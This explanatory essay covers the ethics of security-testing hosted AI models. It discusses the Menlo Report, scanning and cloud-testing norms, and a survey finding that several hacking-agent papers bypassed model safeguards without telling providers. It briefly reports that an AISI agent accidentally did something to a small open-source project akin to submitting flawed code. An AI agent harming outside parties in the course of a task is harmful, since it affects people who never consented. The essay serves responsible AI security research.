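Computer security researchers have argued for years about studies that affect people who never agreed to take part. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate to 2009, when researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which many security conferences still use. Its four principles are beneficence, respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

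Beneficence, which means weighing benefits against harms and reducing the harms, fits AI testing well. Respect for persons is harder to apply because it normally involves consent, and a tester can't ask the other customers whose requests are in the same batch. The provider can't fully represent them because it has its own interest in the result. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. Users of the tested model may benefit from a fix, but the owner of a server that an agent breaks into may gain nothing.

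Hantke and colleagues also describe how University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking its developers, who objected. AISI's agent accidentally did something similar to a smaller project.

Internet scanning offers more practical rules. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) searched for AI servers that people had left open to the internet. It limited its scan rate to avoid congesting any single network and sent only read-only requests. Limiting requests works for scanning because each probe is small, but language model testers also need to limit tokens. Scanners also commonly let network owners opt out, but other users of a model can't opt out of a test they don't know about.

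Large cloud companies generally let customers attack the machines they rent without asking first, but forbid attempts to overload the service or reach other customers' systems. This rule depends on a clear boundary between customers, which a hosted model lacks because the tester attacks the same model and filters that everyone else uses. The ban on overloading is easy to apply to hosted models, but permission to attack one's own system covers little more than the tester's own instructions and application.

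### What AI security papers report

Researchers who study overloading have mostly kept their heaviest tests off systems the public uses, as Wang and colleagues did. For *ThinkTrap* (2025), researchers ran the stress tests on a university cluster with the administrators' permission and told every provider whose model they had evaluated about the weakness. For *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of leaks between users of the same server, the researchers played both attacker and victim on their own systems.

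Testers have to use the live service when they study a commercial product. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) used dedicated test accounts on live services and states that its tests caused no disruption to other users. Outside testers can't see how long other customers wait, so they have to base such a claim on the size and pace of their tests.

Papers on hacking agents describe protections for the laboratory more consistently than protections for other people. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers and found that 91% described at least one precaution against damage by the agent, such as a sandbox, but only 33% described more than one. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the provider. Four papers described reaching a practice target over the public internet, where an accident could have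 affected strangers, but didn't document an ethics review. Happe and Cito recommend a review in such cases. They measured only what papers reported, so some researchers may have taken other precautions.

The USENIX Security conference made ethics sections mandatory in 2025 and rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that stricter rules would lead people to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the risks.

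Even a thorough ethics section may leave out the effect on other users. None of the 11 points that Happe and Cito checked concerns the load on a shared service or the people who share the tester's account. Researchers could cover both in two sentences that give the number of requests and tokens, the hours of the test, the type of account, and any warnings or errors they received.
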